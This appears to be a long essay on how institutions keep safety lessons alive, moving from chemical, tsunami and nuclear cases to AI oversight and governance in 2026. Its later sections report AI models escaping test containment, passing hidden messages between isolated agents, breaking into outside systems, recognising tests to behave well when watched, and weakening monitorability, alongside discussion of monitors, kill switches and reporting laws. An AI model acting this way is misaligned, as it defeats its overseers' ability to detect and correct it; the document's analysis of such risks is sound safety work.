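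The board has kept working on other cases. In August 2026 it disclosed that a contractor had found a chemical tank at a Washington state paper mill "not fit for continued service" ten months before the tank failed and killed 11 people (Rush, 2026, *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*). In September it explained a 2025 explosion at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania that caused $95 million in property damage (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*). Preventing one such explosion every seven years would roughly cover the board's budget, before counting any lives saved.

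The board's recommendations to federal regulators have made slower progress. It wants plants to have equipment for shutting off a leak from a safe distance, and it linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019. The two agencies that the White House says already do this work had left the board's recommendations on such equipment open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

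The two boards have similar powers, so their design doesn't explain why only one is constantly at risk. A likelier explanation is that members of Congress fly every week, while few live beside a chemical plant. Airlines also depend on passengers' confidence, so a respected investigator is useful to them.

### Stones and anniversaries

Tsunami survivors have put up hundreds of stones along Japan's northeastern coast. Many are memorials to the dead, and some are inscribed with advice to run for high ground after an earthquake. The stone at Aneyoshi, a hamlet in Iwate prefecture, reads, "Do not build any homes below this point."

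A tsunami in 1896 killed nearly everyone in Aneyoshi. The survivors and newcomers rebuilt near the shore, and 37 years later another tsunami left only a few people alive. This time the hamlet moved uphill and put up the stone. In March 2011 the water rose to about 40 metres in the valley below and stopped roughly 100 metres short of it, and every house survived. (Four residents, a mother and her three children, died when the water caught their car elsewhere.)

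Other towns spread onto land below their stones, especially as they grew after the Second World War. Fishing families wanted to live near their boats, and sea walls made the low ground seem safe. Taro, which tsunamis had also devastated in 1896 and 1933, stayed by the sea and built a wall about ten metres high. The 2011 tsunami went over it and killed nearly 200 people.

Aneyoshi became famous because it was unusual, so it can't show how often tsunami stones work, but it does suggest what helps. The inscription gives a rule that anyone can follow without knowing the history, and the stone marks the line where the rule applies. The hamlet had already moved, so later generations could obey by staying where they were. A growing town with empty flat land by the harbour has to keep refusing people who want to build there.

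Japan also holds disaster drills on anniversaries. Schools, companies and local governments rehearse every 1 September, the date of the 1923 earthquake that killed about 105,000 people in and around Tokyo. Some coastal towns hold tsunami drills on the anniversary of a past tsunami. The drills recur each year even when there has been no recent disaster, and newcomers learn why the drill is held as well as what to do.

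Drills that commemorate a disaster can teach people the wrong response. In the Unosumai district of Kamaishi, residents practised for tsunamis by gathering at a local disaster centre, which was easier to reach than the official refuge on higher ground. They held one of these drills on 3 March 2011, the anniversary of the 1933 tsunami. When a tsunami struck eight days later, many people ran to the centre. It flooded, and more than a hundred people died there.

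### A warning that has to outlast its authors

Nuclear waste has to be remembered for much longer, because some of it stays dangerous for more than 100,000 years. Early American proposals focused on the message itself. In 1993 experts working for Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, suggested marking a waste repository in New Mexico with huge spikes and menacing earthworks, in case nobody could read the written warnings.

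The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, studied the problem from 2011 to 2018 and recommended against relying on any single message. Its final report describes about 35 mechanisms for countries to combine, including national archives, a short summary file for non-specialists, surface markers, buried time capsules, land-use controls, museums and local traditions. Some work only while people maintain them, and others are meant to last without maintenance.

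The case for overlap is partly arithmetic. If an archive has an 80% chance of surviving any given century, its chance of lasting five centuries is about 33%. With four independent archives, the chance that at least one lasts is about 80%. If people also replace any lost copies from the survivors at the end of each century, which requires an institution, the chance rises to more than 99%, because the memory then disappears only if all four are lost in the same century. The real figure would be lower, because a war or the collapse of a state could destroy several archives at once.

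For a closed waste site in Normandy, France's national waste agency, Andra, keeps one set of records at the site and another in the National Archives, both on long-lasting paper. It also supports a group of local residents who look for ways to pass on the memory of the site. Markers are more controversial, because a mysterious monument might attract the people it is supposed to keep away, as the pyramids attracted robbers.

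### Preparing for the last disaster

A vivid memory can also mislead, because the next disaster may be different or larger. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the governor of Louisiana vowed that nothing like it would happen in the state again. Hurricane Katrina struck forty years later. The Czech University of Life Sciences Prague notes that The Economist compared the two storms to the forgotten Czech floods, but forgetting only partly explains what happened. Betsy had prompted Congress to fund a large system of levees and flood walls. The system was still unfinished in 2005, and some of the walls collapsed before the water reached the top. The memory of Betsy had led many residents to think that somebody had fixed the problem.

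Before the 2011 tsunami, schoolchildren in Unosumai, Japan, had learned from earlier disasters that they should run, but were taught not to rely on those disasters to predict how far the water would come. Toshitaka Katada, a disaster engineer who helped design their training, told them not to trust the official hazard maps, which were based largely on past tsunamis and showed their schools outside the danger zone. When the tsunami came, the pupils ran to their assigned refuge, found that it didn't look safe, and kept climbing. The refuge later flooded.

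### Writing the reason beside the rule

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who spent decades at the British company ICI, thought that organizations have no memory beyond that of their staff, who eventually move on. His book *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) describes companies that repeated their own accidents after the staff who remembered the first one had left. Sometimes a new manager had dropped a precaution because it looked like a pointless expense.

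Kletz's main remedy was to write the reason beside each rule, with a short account of the accident that prompted it. He thought nobody should remove equipment or abandon a procedure before finding out why it was there. An American rule on checking for boric acid, for example, could include a paragraph about the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid, with a photograph, so that any official who wanted to cut those checks would see the damage first. Kletz also wanted every control room to keep a folder of old accident reports, including some from other companies, for newcomers to read.

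Recording the reason for a rule also helps when the next disaster differs from the last. Successors who know only the rule can either obey it or drop it. If they also know the reason, they can see that a new danger resembles the old one even though the rule doesn't mention it, or that the equipment that made the rule necessary no longer exists. They can then safely remove obsolete rules, which leaves staff more time for the others.

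No one seems to have tested whether plants that do this have fewer accidents, but it takes little enough effort to be worth trying. The reasons are much easier to record soon after an accident, while everyone still knows them, even though writing them down seems unnecessary then.

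## Why might designs from settled technologies fail with advancing AI?

Recording the reason for a rule helps as long as the danger stays much the same, and boilers, dikes and reactors change slowly enough for this to work. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) release stronger models every few months, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much they can borrow from older industries.

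The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes once worked alongside engineers building missile guidance systems. They knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to predict its behaviour, then tested the predictions. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes says he thinks nobody could write so exact a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. He quotes and disagrees with Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" smart people had ever made.

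But Byrnes also calls these practices the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time, and complains that AI companies mostly lack the culture, the time and even the desire to follow them. The two therefore disagree less about whether AI needs this rigour than about whether anyone yet knows how to supply it. One commenter suggested starting with narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Much of the case against borrowing from settled technologies depends on whether evidence from one model, or one set of conditions, carries over to the next.

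### A clean record when the hazard doubles

The rule of three assumes a constant accident rate. Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that the rate doubles every year and is now *r* accidents a year. It was then r × 2^(−t) *t* years ago, and the expected number of accidents over the whole past is

∫₀^∞ r × 2^(−t) dt = r / ln 2 ≈ 1.44r

If the accident rate doubles every year and is now *r* per year, the expected number of accidents over a long past is about 1.44*r*, as many as a constant rate of *r* would produce in 1.44 years. Even a very long quiet record therefore provides only about 1.44 years' worth of evidence about today's rate, and half of that comes from the latest year. The chance of no accidents is about e^(−1.44*r*), which falls below 5% only when *r* is above about 2.1. The 95% upper bound on today's rate therefore never falls below about 2.1 accidents per year, whereas twenty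 quiet years at a constant rate would bring it down to 0.15.

With yearly doubling, the coming year also has as many expected accidents as the entire past. Slower growth makes the problem milder without removing it:

| The hazard doubles every | An endless quiet past is worth | Lowest possible upper bound, accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 years | 4.2 |
| Year | 1.4 years | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 1.0 |
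| 5 years | 7.2 years | 0.42 |
| 10 years | 14.4 years | 0.21 |

Pooling records from many units also helps less when the hazard is growing. Naval Reactors (2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the US Navy had 97 reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. If the accident rate was constant, that record puts its upper bound at about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. If the hazard had doubled every year, even a fleet that had always had 97 reactors would have only 140 reactor-years' worth of evidence about the current rate, and the upper bound would be one accident per 47 reactor-years.

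Nobody has measured how fast the danger from AI is growing. Safeguards are improving too, and if they improve as fast as capability, the hazard might not rise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. Its testers took minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in a later generation, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

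An old model's record can sometimes also count towards its successor's. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes statistical methods for doing this when there is evidence that the new system is "no worse" than the old one. That evidence has to come from testing the new model, not from the old model's record.

A better reply is that small AI incidents are frequent. If there are a hundred precursors for every serious accident, 1.44 years without a precursor puts the upper bound at about 0.02 serious accidents a year instead of 2.1. Real AI systems have had precursors, however. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents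 across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and by October it could resume most of its work. Few industries can correct their practice so quickly without a disaster. But the ratio of small incidents to large ones may change with each new model.

### Reviews without a settled standard

If the hazard doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold between safety reviews held ten years apart. A developer that releases two major models a year would release twenty in that time. Reviewing every six months would limit the growth between reviews to about 41%, and reviewing before each release would cover every generation of models.

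Reviewers also need a standard to compare the model with, and the lack of one is harder to fix. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies in these older industries commonly define how much risk is acceptable. AI developers mostly watch for loosely defined conditions and respond with loosely defined measures. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several risk management practices. The institute hopes to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

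Such standards are difficult to write. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that modern aircraft accidents caused by software, such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX, have all come from mistakes in the safety requirements rather than from software that failed to meet them. A general-purpose model makes those mistakes more likely because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it.

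Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They think the safety pledges that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 focus too narrowly on malicious users of very powerful systems. Mediocre AI could also do great damage if enough people rely on it. They say that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, gives very low confidence because no theory exists for turning the results into a measured degree of assurance about how the model will behave in use. They also warn of complacency and confirmation bias, which were widespread in the Nimrod's safety case.

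They still want AI developers to use safety cases, but to update them much more often, with software that feeds new test results into the argument. They also recommend guards, which are simple, separate systems that check what a complicated one is doing. A reactor's protection system, for example, can work from a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling everything in the core.

Naval Reactors partly shows how to manage a technology that lacks standards, because it began when nobody had used a reactor to power a ship. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years* counts 33 different designs since then, roughly one every two years, so the programme didn't just repeat one safe design. But its engineers understood how their reactors worked and could refuse a change until they were satisfied. The example supports starting reviews before the standards are complete, but it doesn't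 show that reviewers could keep up with AI.

Hollander, an engineer who spent years testing chips and self-driving cars, considers those industries a better parallel for AI. Self-driving cars are especially relevant because their makers are still developing the testing methods along with the product.

### Failures that give no small warning

The NRC can calculate how close a reactor came to melting because engineers know most of the paths to a meltdown. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI could cause a disaster. Byrnes illustrates this with an old worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Tests at a tenth and then a fifth of the planned yield would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

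A small gain in ability can also have a large effect. Suppose an AI agent can cause a disaster only by succeeding at ten steps in a row. If its chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.1% to about 35%. Someone who counted only completed disasters would get almost no warning of this change.

But the weaker agent in that example would fail about a thousand times for each success, and most of those failures would leave traces. AISI reported one such case, in which a mistake had made a cyber test impossible to solve. The model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A reporting system that collects clumsy attempts like this can warn of more competent ones, provided the AI doesn't wait to act until it is likely to succeed.

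Some protections also work when nobody knows how an accident would happen. A commenter on Byrnes's essay recommended Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify unacceptable outcomes and the conditions that make those outcomes possible, then design the system to avoid those conditions. For example, restricting an agent's internet access can prevent several kinds of failure, including some that nobody has imagined.

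### Systems that respond to being watched

Unlike corroding reactor lids, people sometimes hide their faults, as the guards at Y-12 and the sailors at Charleston did. Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers, argues in *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?* that safety engineering is a poor guide because it mostly deals with unexpected interactions between parts and rarely with an opponent. He finds a closer analogy in companies that guard against dishonest employees.

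A test becomes unreliable if the model can recognise it. Passing 300 tests in a row would normally rule out a failure rate above 1%. But a model with a 1% failure rate that recognises 90% of tests, and behaves well in those, has about a 74% chance of passing all 300. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, says frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

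That report, which drew on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on features of current models that were likely to erode. For example, overseers can read the reasoning that many models write out as they work. The experts disagreed about whether watching a model's actions would be enough without access to that reasoning.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that by December many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor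 through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI used indirect measures, but its conclusion is more credible because a developer has little to gain from announcing this about its own products.

The May report warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracked many of these properties, whereas an inspector who can't get into a plant knows it. AISI has now begun tracking them. Overseers could treat a decline in monitorability as itself a precursor and respond before it causes them to miss an incident.

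### Cheap copies, shared faults

AI is in some ways easier to oversee than the people and machines that older designs protect against. Shlegeris points out that a developer chooses what access an AI has and can watch it constantly, while employees go home at night. The developer can also stage realistic temptations and see what the AI does.

Copying also makes testing faster. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that extreme risks can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one machine. A million copies of an AI system could together complete those hours in four months.

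The copies share their faults, however, so their results aren't independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, at worst, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". Under a standard formula for estimating an average, if every pair of test results has a correlation of 0.01, a million tests provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. Repeating the same test won't reduce the correlation, though testing in varied conditions may.

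Shared faults also weaken the common safeguard of having a second person check important work. If 1% of employees are dishonest and a company picks reviewers at random, the worker and the reviewer are both dishonest in about 1 of 10,000 cases. If a model has a 1% chance of being dishonest in every copy, and one copy reviews another's work, the chance that both are dishonest is 1 in 100. Using a different model as the reviewer helps only if the two don't share the fault.

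### Watchers that leave it to somebody else

Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. This seems to avoid the fatigue and boredom that make people less vigilant during quiet periods. Unlike an airport screener, a monitor whose software and instructions don't change should check its millionth log as thoroughly as its first. But automated monitors can overlook dangers for other reasons.

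*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another. In one task they built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. They couldn't do both, because even if they treated only 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test cases, the average would be $1,445.

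The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore didn't predict how its teams would do on another.

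Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole, to notice the harm and to try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, but they explained the gap in the recommender task much less well.

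Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including giving agents a group chat and having them review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also didn't bring teams up to the single agent's level. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought teams close to the single agent's level in both tasks, except for one model on the recommender task.

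The study shows that a team of tireless agents can still leave a danger unchecked. Its result fits Proctor's conclusion that some intelligence analysts have to specialize in warning. But the study covered only Anthropic's models, and its agents were building software under conflicting goals, so it doesn't show how a dedicated monitor behaves after a year without an incident.

### The cost of stopping alone

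Competition makes all of these problems harder to fix. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 0.2% chance a year of causing an accident that would cost every one of them $100 billion. A developer could halve its own risk by spending $500 million a year on slower, more careful work. That would save it only $100 million a year on average, so it has no financial reason to do so. If all ten did it, each would save $1 billion. (This leaves out the harm to everyone else, which is the main reason to care.)

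A software engineer commenting on Byrnes's essay wrote that each step up in reliability beyond about 99.9% requires far more money and a far greater loss of speed than the last. A careful developer may therefore fall behind even if its customers value safety. Safety and speed also compete inside a company. A commenter on *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* argued that having two priorities is much the same as having none, because staff who must deliver both speed and reliability can use each as an excuse for failing at the other.

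Older industries have faced competitive pressure too, and rules that bind every competitor relieve much of it. American nuclear utilities accepted INPO's inspections partly because all of them did and because the NRC backed INPO. Naval Reactors had no competitors, so it didn't face this pressure. AI developers work in several countries, so one government's rule won't cover them all, though it can cover everyone who sells to its citizens.

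### Would a faster version be enough?

People can answer some of these objections by using the older designs more often, but other objections mean a design will fail however often it is used.

| Objection | Would a faster version work? | What the objection defeats |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard keeps growing | Yes, for reviews and counts of small incidents | Relaxing because of a long clean record |
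| There is no settled standard | Partly, if reviewers revise the standard for each new model | Comparison with a fixed rulebook |
| Serious failures may have no precursors | No | Using incident counts to measure the whole danger |
| The system responds to being watched | No, if it can recognise the faster tests too | Tests and reports that the system can influence |
| Automated watchers leave the task to others | No, but naming one responsible agent may help | Responsibility shared by everyone |
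| Competitors gain from a pause | No, but a rule for all of them would help | Voluntary restraint by one company |

The most serious case is a system that can hide early warning signs. If a dangerous system is just as likely as a safe one to show no warning signs, then by Bayes' rule their absence should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, however long it lasts. Drills, incident reports and warning units can't correct this if they all depend on behaviour that the system controls. Limits on what the system can reach still reduce the damage it could do, provided the system can't get around them.

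## Which designs does AI governance have, and which could it adopt?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around limits like these. The company was testing their hacking skills on machines that should have had no internet access, but the models, mainly an unreleased research model, could still use an internal service that supplies software components. They left files there to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They also reached the internet through the service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI started its security response the next day, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

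OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

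AI has had incidents in 2026, and companies adopted many of their current safeguards in the months after the July break-in. Pandemic budgets and nuclear inspections also grew after a shock, then shrank. How well AI oversight would survive ten years without incidents depends mostly on who could end each part of it and how easily.

### Reporting laws

Reporting is the design with the most law behind it.

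| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million a year | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What | Critical safety incidents; large developers also summarize the risks of using models internally | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and what the provider did about them |
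| When | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; summaries every three months | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay", which the code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
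| In force? | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it obeys the AI Act. Illinois has passed SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

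California's law, SB 53, has a serious gap because its definition of an incident mostly requires somebody to get hurt. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The law didn't cover OpenAI's break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

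A duty to report only actual harm produces almost no reports in a quiet period, and lawmakers could easily mistake the lack of reports for safety. Naval Reactors avoids this by collecting reports of blown fuses. The nearest equivalent in SB 53 is the summary of internal risks, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes as due every three months. Like the letters from submarine captains, it is due whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the law also lets a developer propose another "reasonable schedule", so the interval could be longer.

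The public will see little of the incident reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The reporting law doesn't require anyone to answer a report. Air traffic controllers' warnings about helicopters over the Potomac had the same weakness. Requiring a written reply within 90 days would add little work.

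Congress could also override the state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a federal law should mainly set a floor that states can exceed (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). New York has prepared for a milder outcome by letting its new office accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

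### Inspectors who need an invitation

No AI inspectorate has powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The UK AI Security Institute employs skilled testers and in 2025 reported a budget of £66 million a year, but it has no legal right to enter a developer's offices or demand a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. Its American counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, also relies on agreements and is much smaller. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in 2024, when the nuclear regulator's budget was more than $900 million.

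The American body also shows that an office is easy to redirect when no statute protects it. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, without needing a vote in Congress, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness.

Some AI companies have begun letting in outside assessors voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations taking part in a pilot (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). The assessors work in a secure area on site. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants a law requiring every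 frontier developer to give such evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

These assessors resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and they could reveal incidents that nobody reported, as radar did for the helicopter data. Cooling-off periods address a problem seen in offshore drilling, where an inspector examined a company while negotiating for a job there. But a resident nuclear inspector's right to be in the plant doesn't depend on the owner's goodwill, whereas an AI company could decline to renew an assessor it found troublesome. An assessor who expects this may go easier on the company.

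The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for something similar. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino describes four layers that each company should have: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to see that faults are fixed. The structure is sensible, and the board committee gives auditors someone senior to report to. However, President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it creates no legal requirements.

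### Making the case for each model

Companies write their own rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels that require stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching it required OpenAI to use stronger safeguards, so this kind of trigger can work without an accident.

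But the company that sets a threshold can also move it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, when it saw Astra approaching the Critical level. OpenAI tightened the rules that time, but since 2025 its framework has also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026, partly because stopping alone might leave less careful developers in the lead.

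Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report as grounds for not pausing, before it announced its own delay in training. A long report may be excellent, but its length doesn't show that it is. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case was also long, and the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

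OpenAI wants to go beyond reports to full safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

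OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Employees then use the model in their work, where it can reach the internet, company messages and source code. Finally, the public gets access. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to examine both the model and its safeguards.

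Reviewing a model before internal use is better than reviewing it only before public release. A model can do damage inside the company, as the hacking models did, and employees may use it for months before customers do. The main weakness is that the review is internal. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. No outsider can stop a model from proceeding, whereas a nuclear operator's periodic safety review ends with a regulator's decision.

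California's SB 53 gives companies' own rules some force by allowing the state to fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. The developer can change the framework but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Critics would learn that a company had lowered its standard, but they couldn't block the change.

OpenAI has made one promise that is harder to withdraw. To get permission for its corporate restructuring, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its mission, considers this the most important of 20 concessions. Attorneys general rarely have such leverage over AI developers, because few developers need their permission for anything.

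### Drills inside the computer

OpenAI continually tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out in other ways. This is a better drill than most industries can run, because the models can try new attacks every day, while a national pandemic exercise takes months to arrange. The models also get better at attacking with each generation.

Models that test containment by attempting escapes may share blind spots with the model being contained, since the same company trained both. Human testers and models from other developers should also attempt escapes. A testing model could also find a weakness and deliberately not report it, so a long period without a successful escape is less reassuring than it looks.

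Vigilance requires stopping a breach as well as detecting it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

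OpenAI has since built a system called the Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts where the model runs, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each program. If the Control Room itself fails, the frontier models it covers stop producing output too. (The 35 seconds come from permissions that the computers store temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.)

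Two and a half hours is about 250 times as long as 35 seconds. In September most of the delay came before anyone stopped the job, so a fast switch would have helped only if someone had used it sooner. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so staff hesitation no longer delays the stop in that case. For less obvious cases, OpenAI could plant fake breaches at random and record how long staff take to order a stop. Publishing the times would let outsiders see whether staff respond more slowly in quiet years.

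According to a headline in The Next Web, OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of 20% in computing power. After ten years without an escape, a manager who wants to train a larger model will be very tempted to cut the monitoring and use that computing power for training.

Governments have practised responding to AI incidents less. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises with companies in 2024 on security incidents involving AI, and used them to write a guide to sharing information. A model that escapes its developer's control would raise other questions, such as who can order a data centre to disconnect. Amodei says the White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Regular exercises should test that line, preferably with staff on both sides who don't know the scenario in advance.

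### What does a pause buy?

OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed specific alarms, but Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's latest pause. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. This is a rare example of a company delaying a model without a disaster of its own to justify it, though the delay came at the end of a year full of incidents.

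The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities very little. Its model's median estimate is two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay may help security more than it slows capabilities, since the company planned to use the time to protect the weights from theft.

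Amodei also announced an experiment. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. For legislation, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
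|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from the same forecasting model, with wide uncertainty. The second row generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. A wait also gives evaluators time to study a model before its work shapes the next one. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait and, eventually, an international agreement to slow down.

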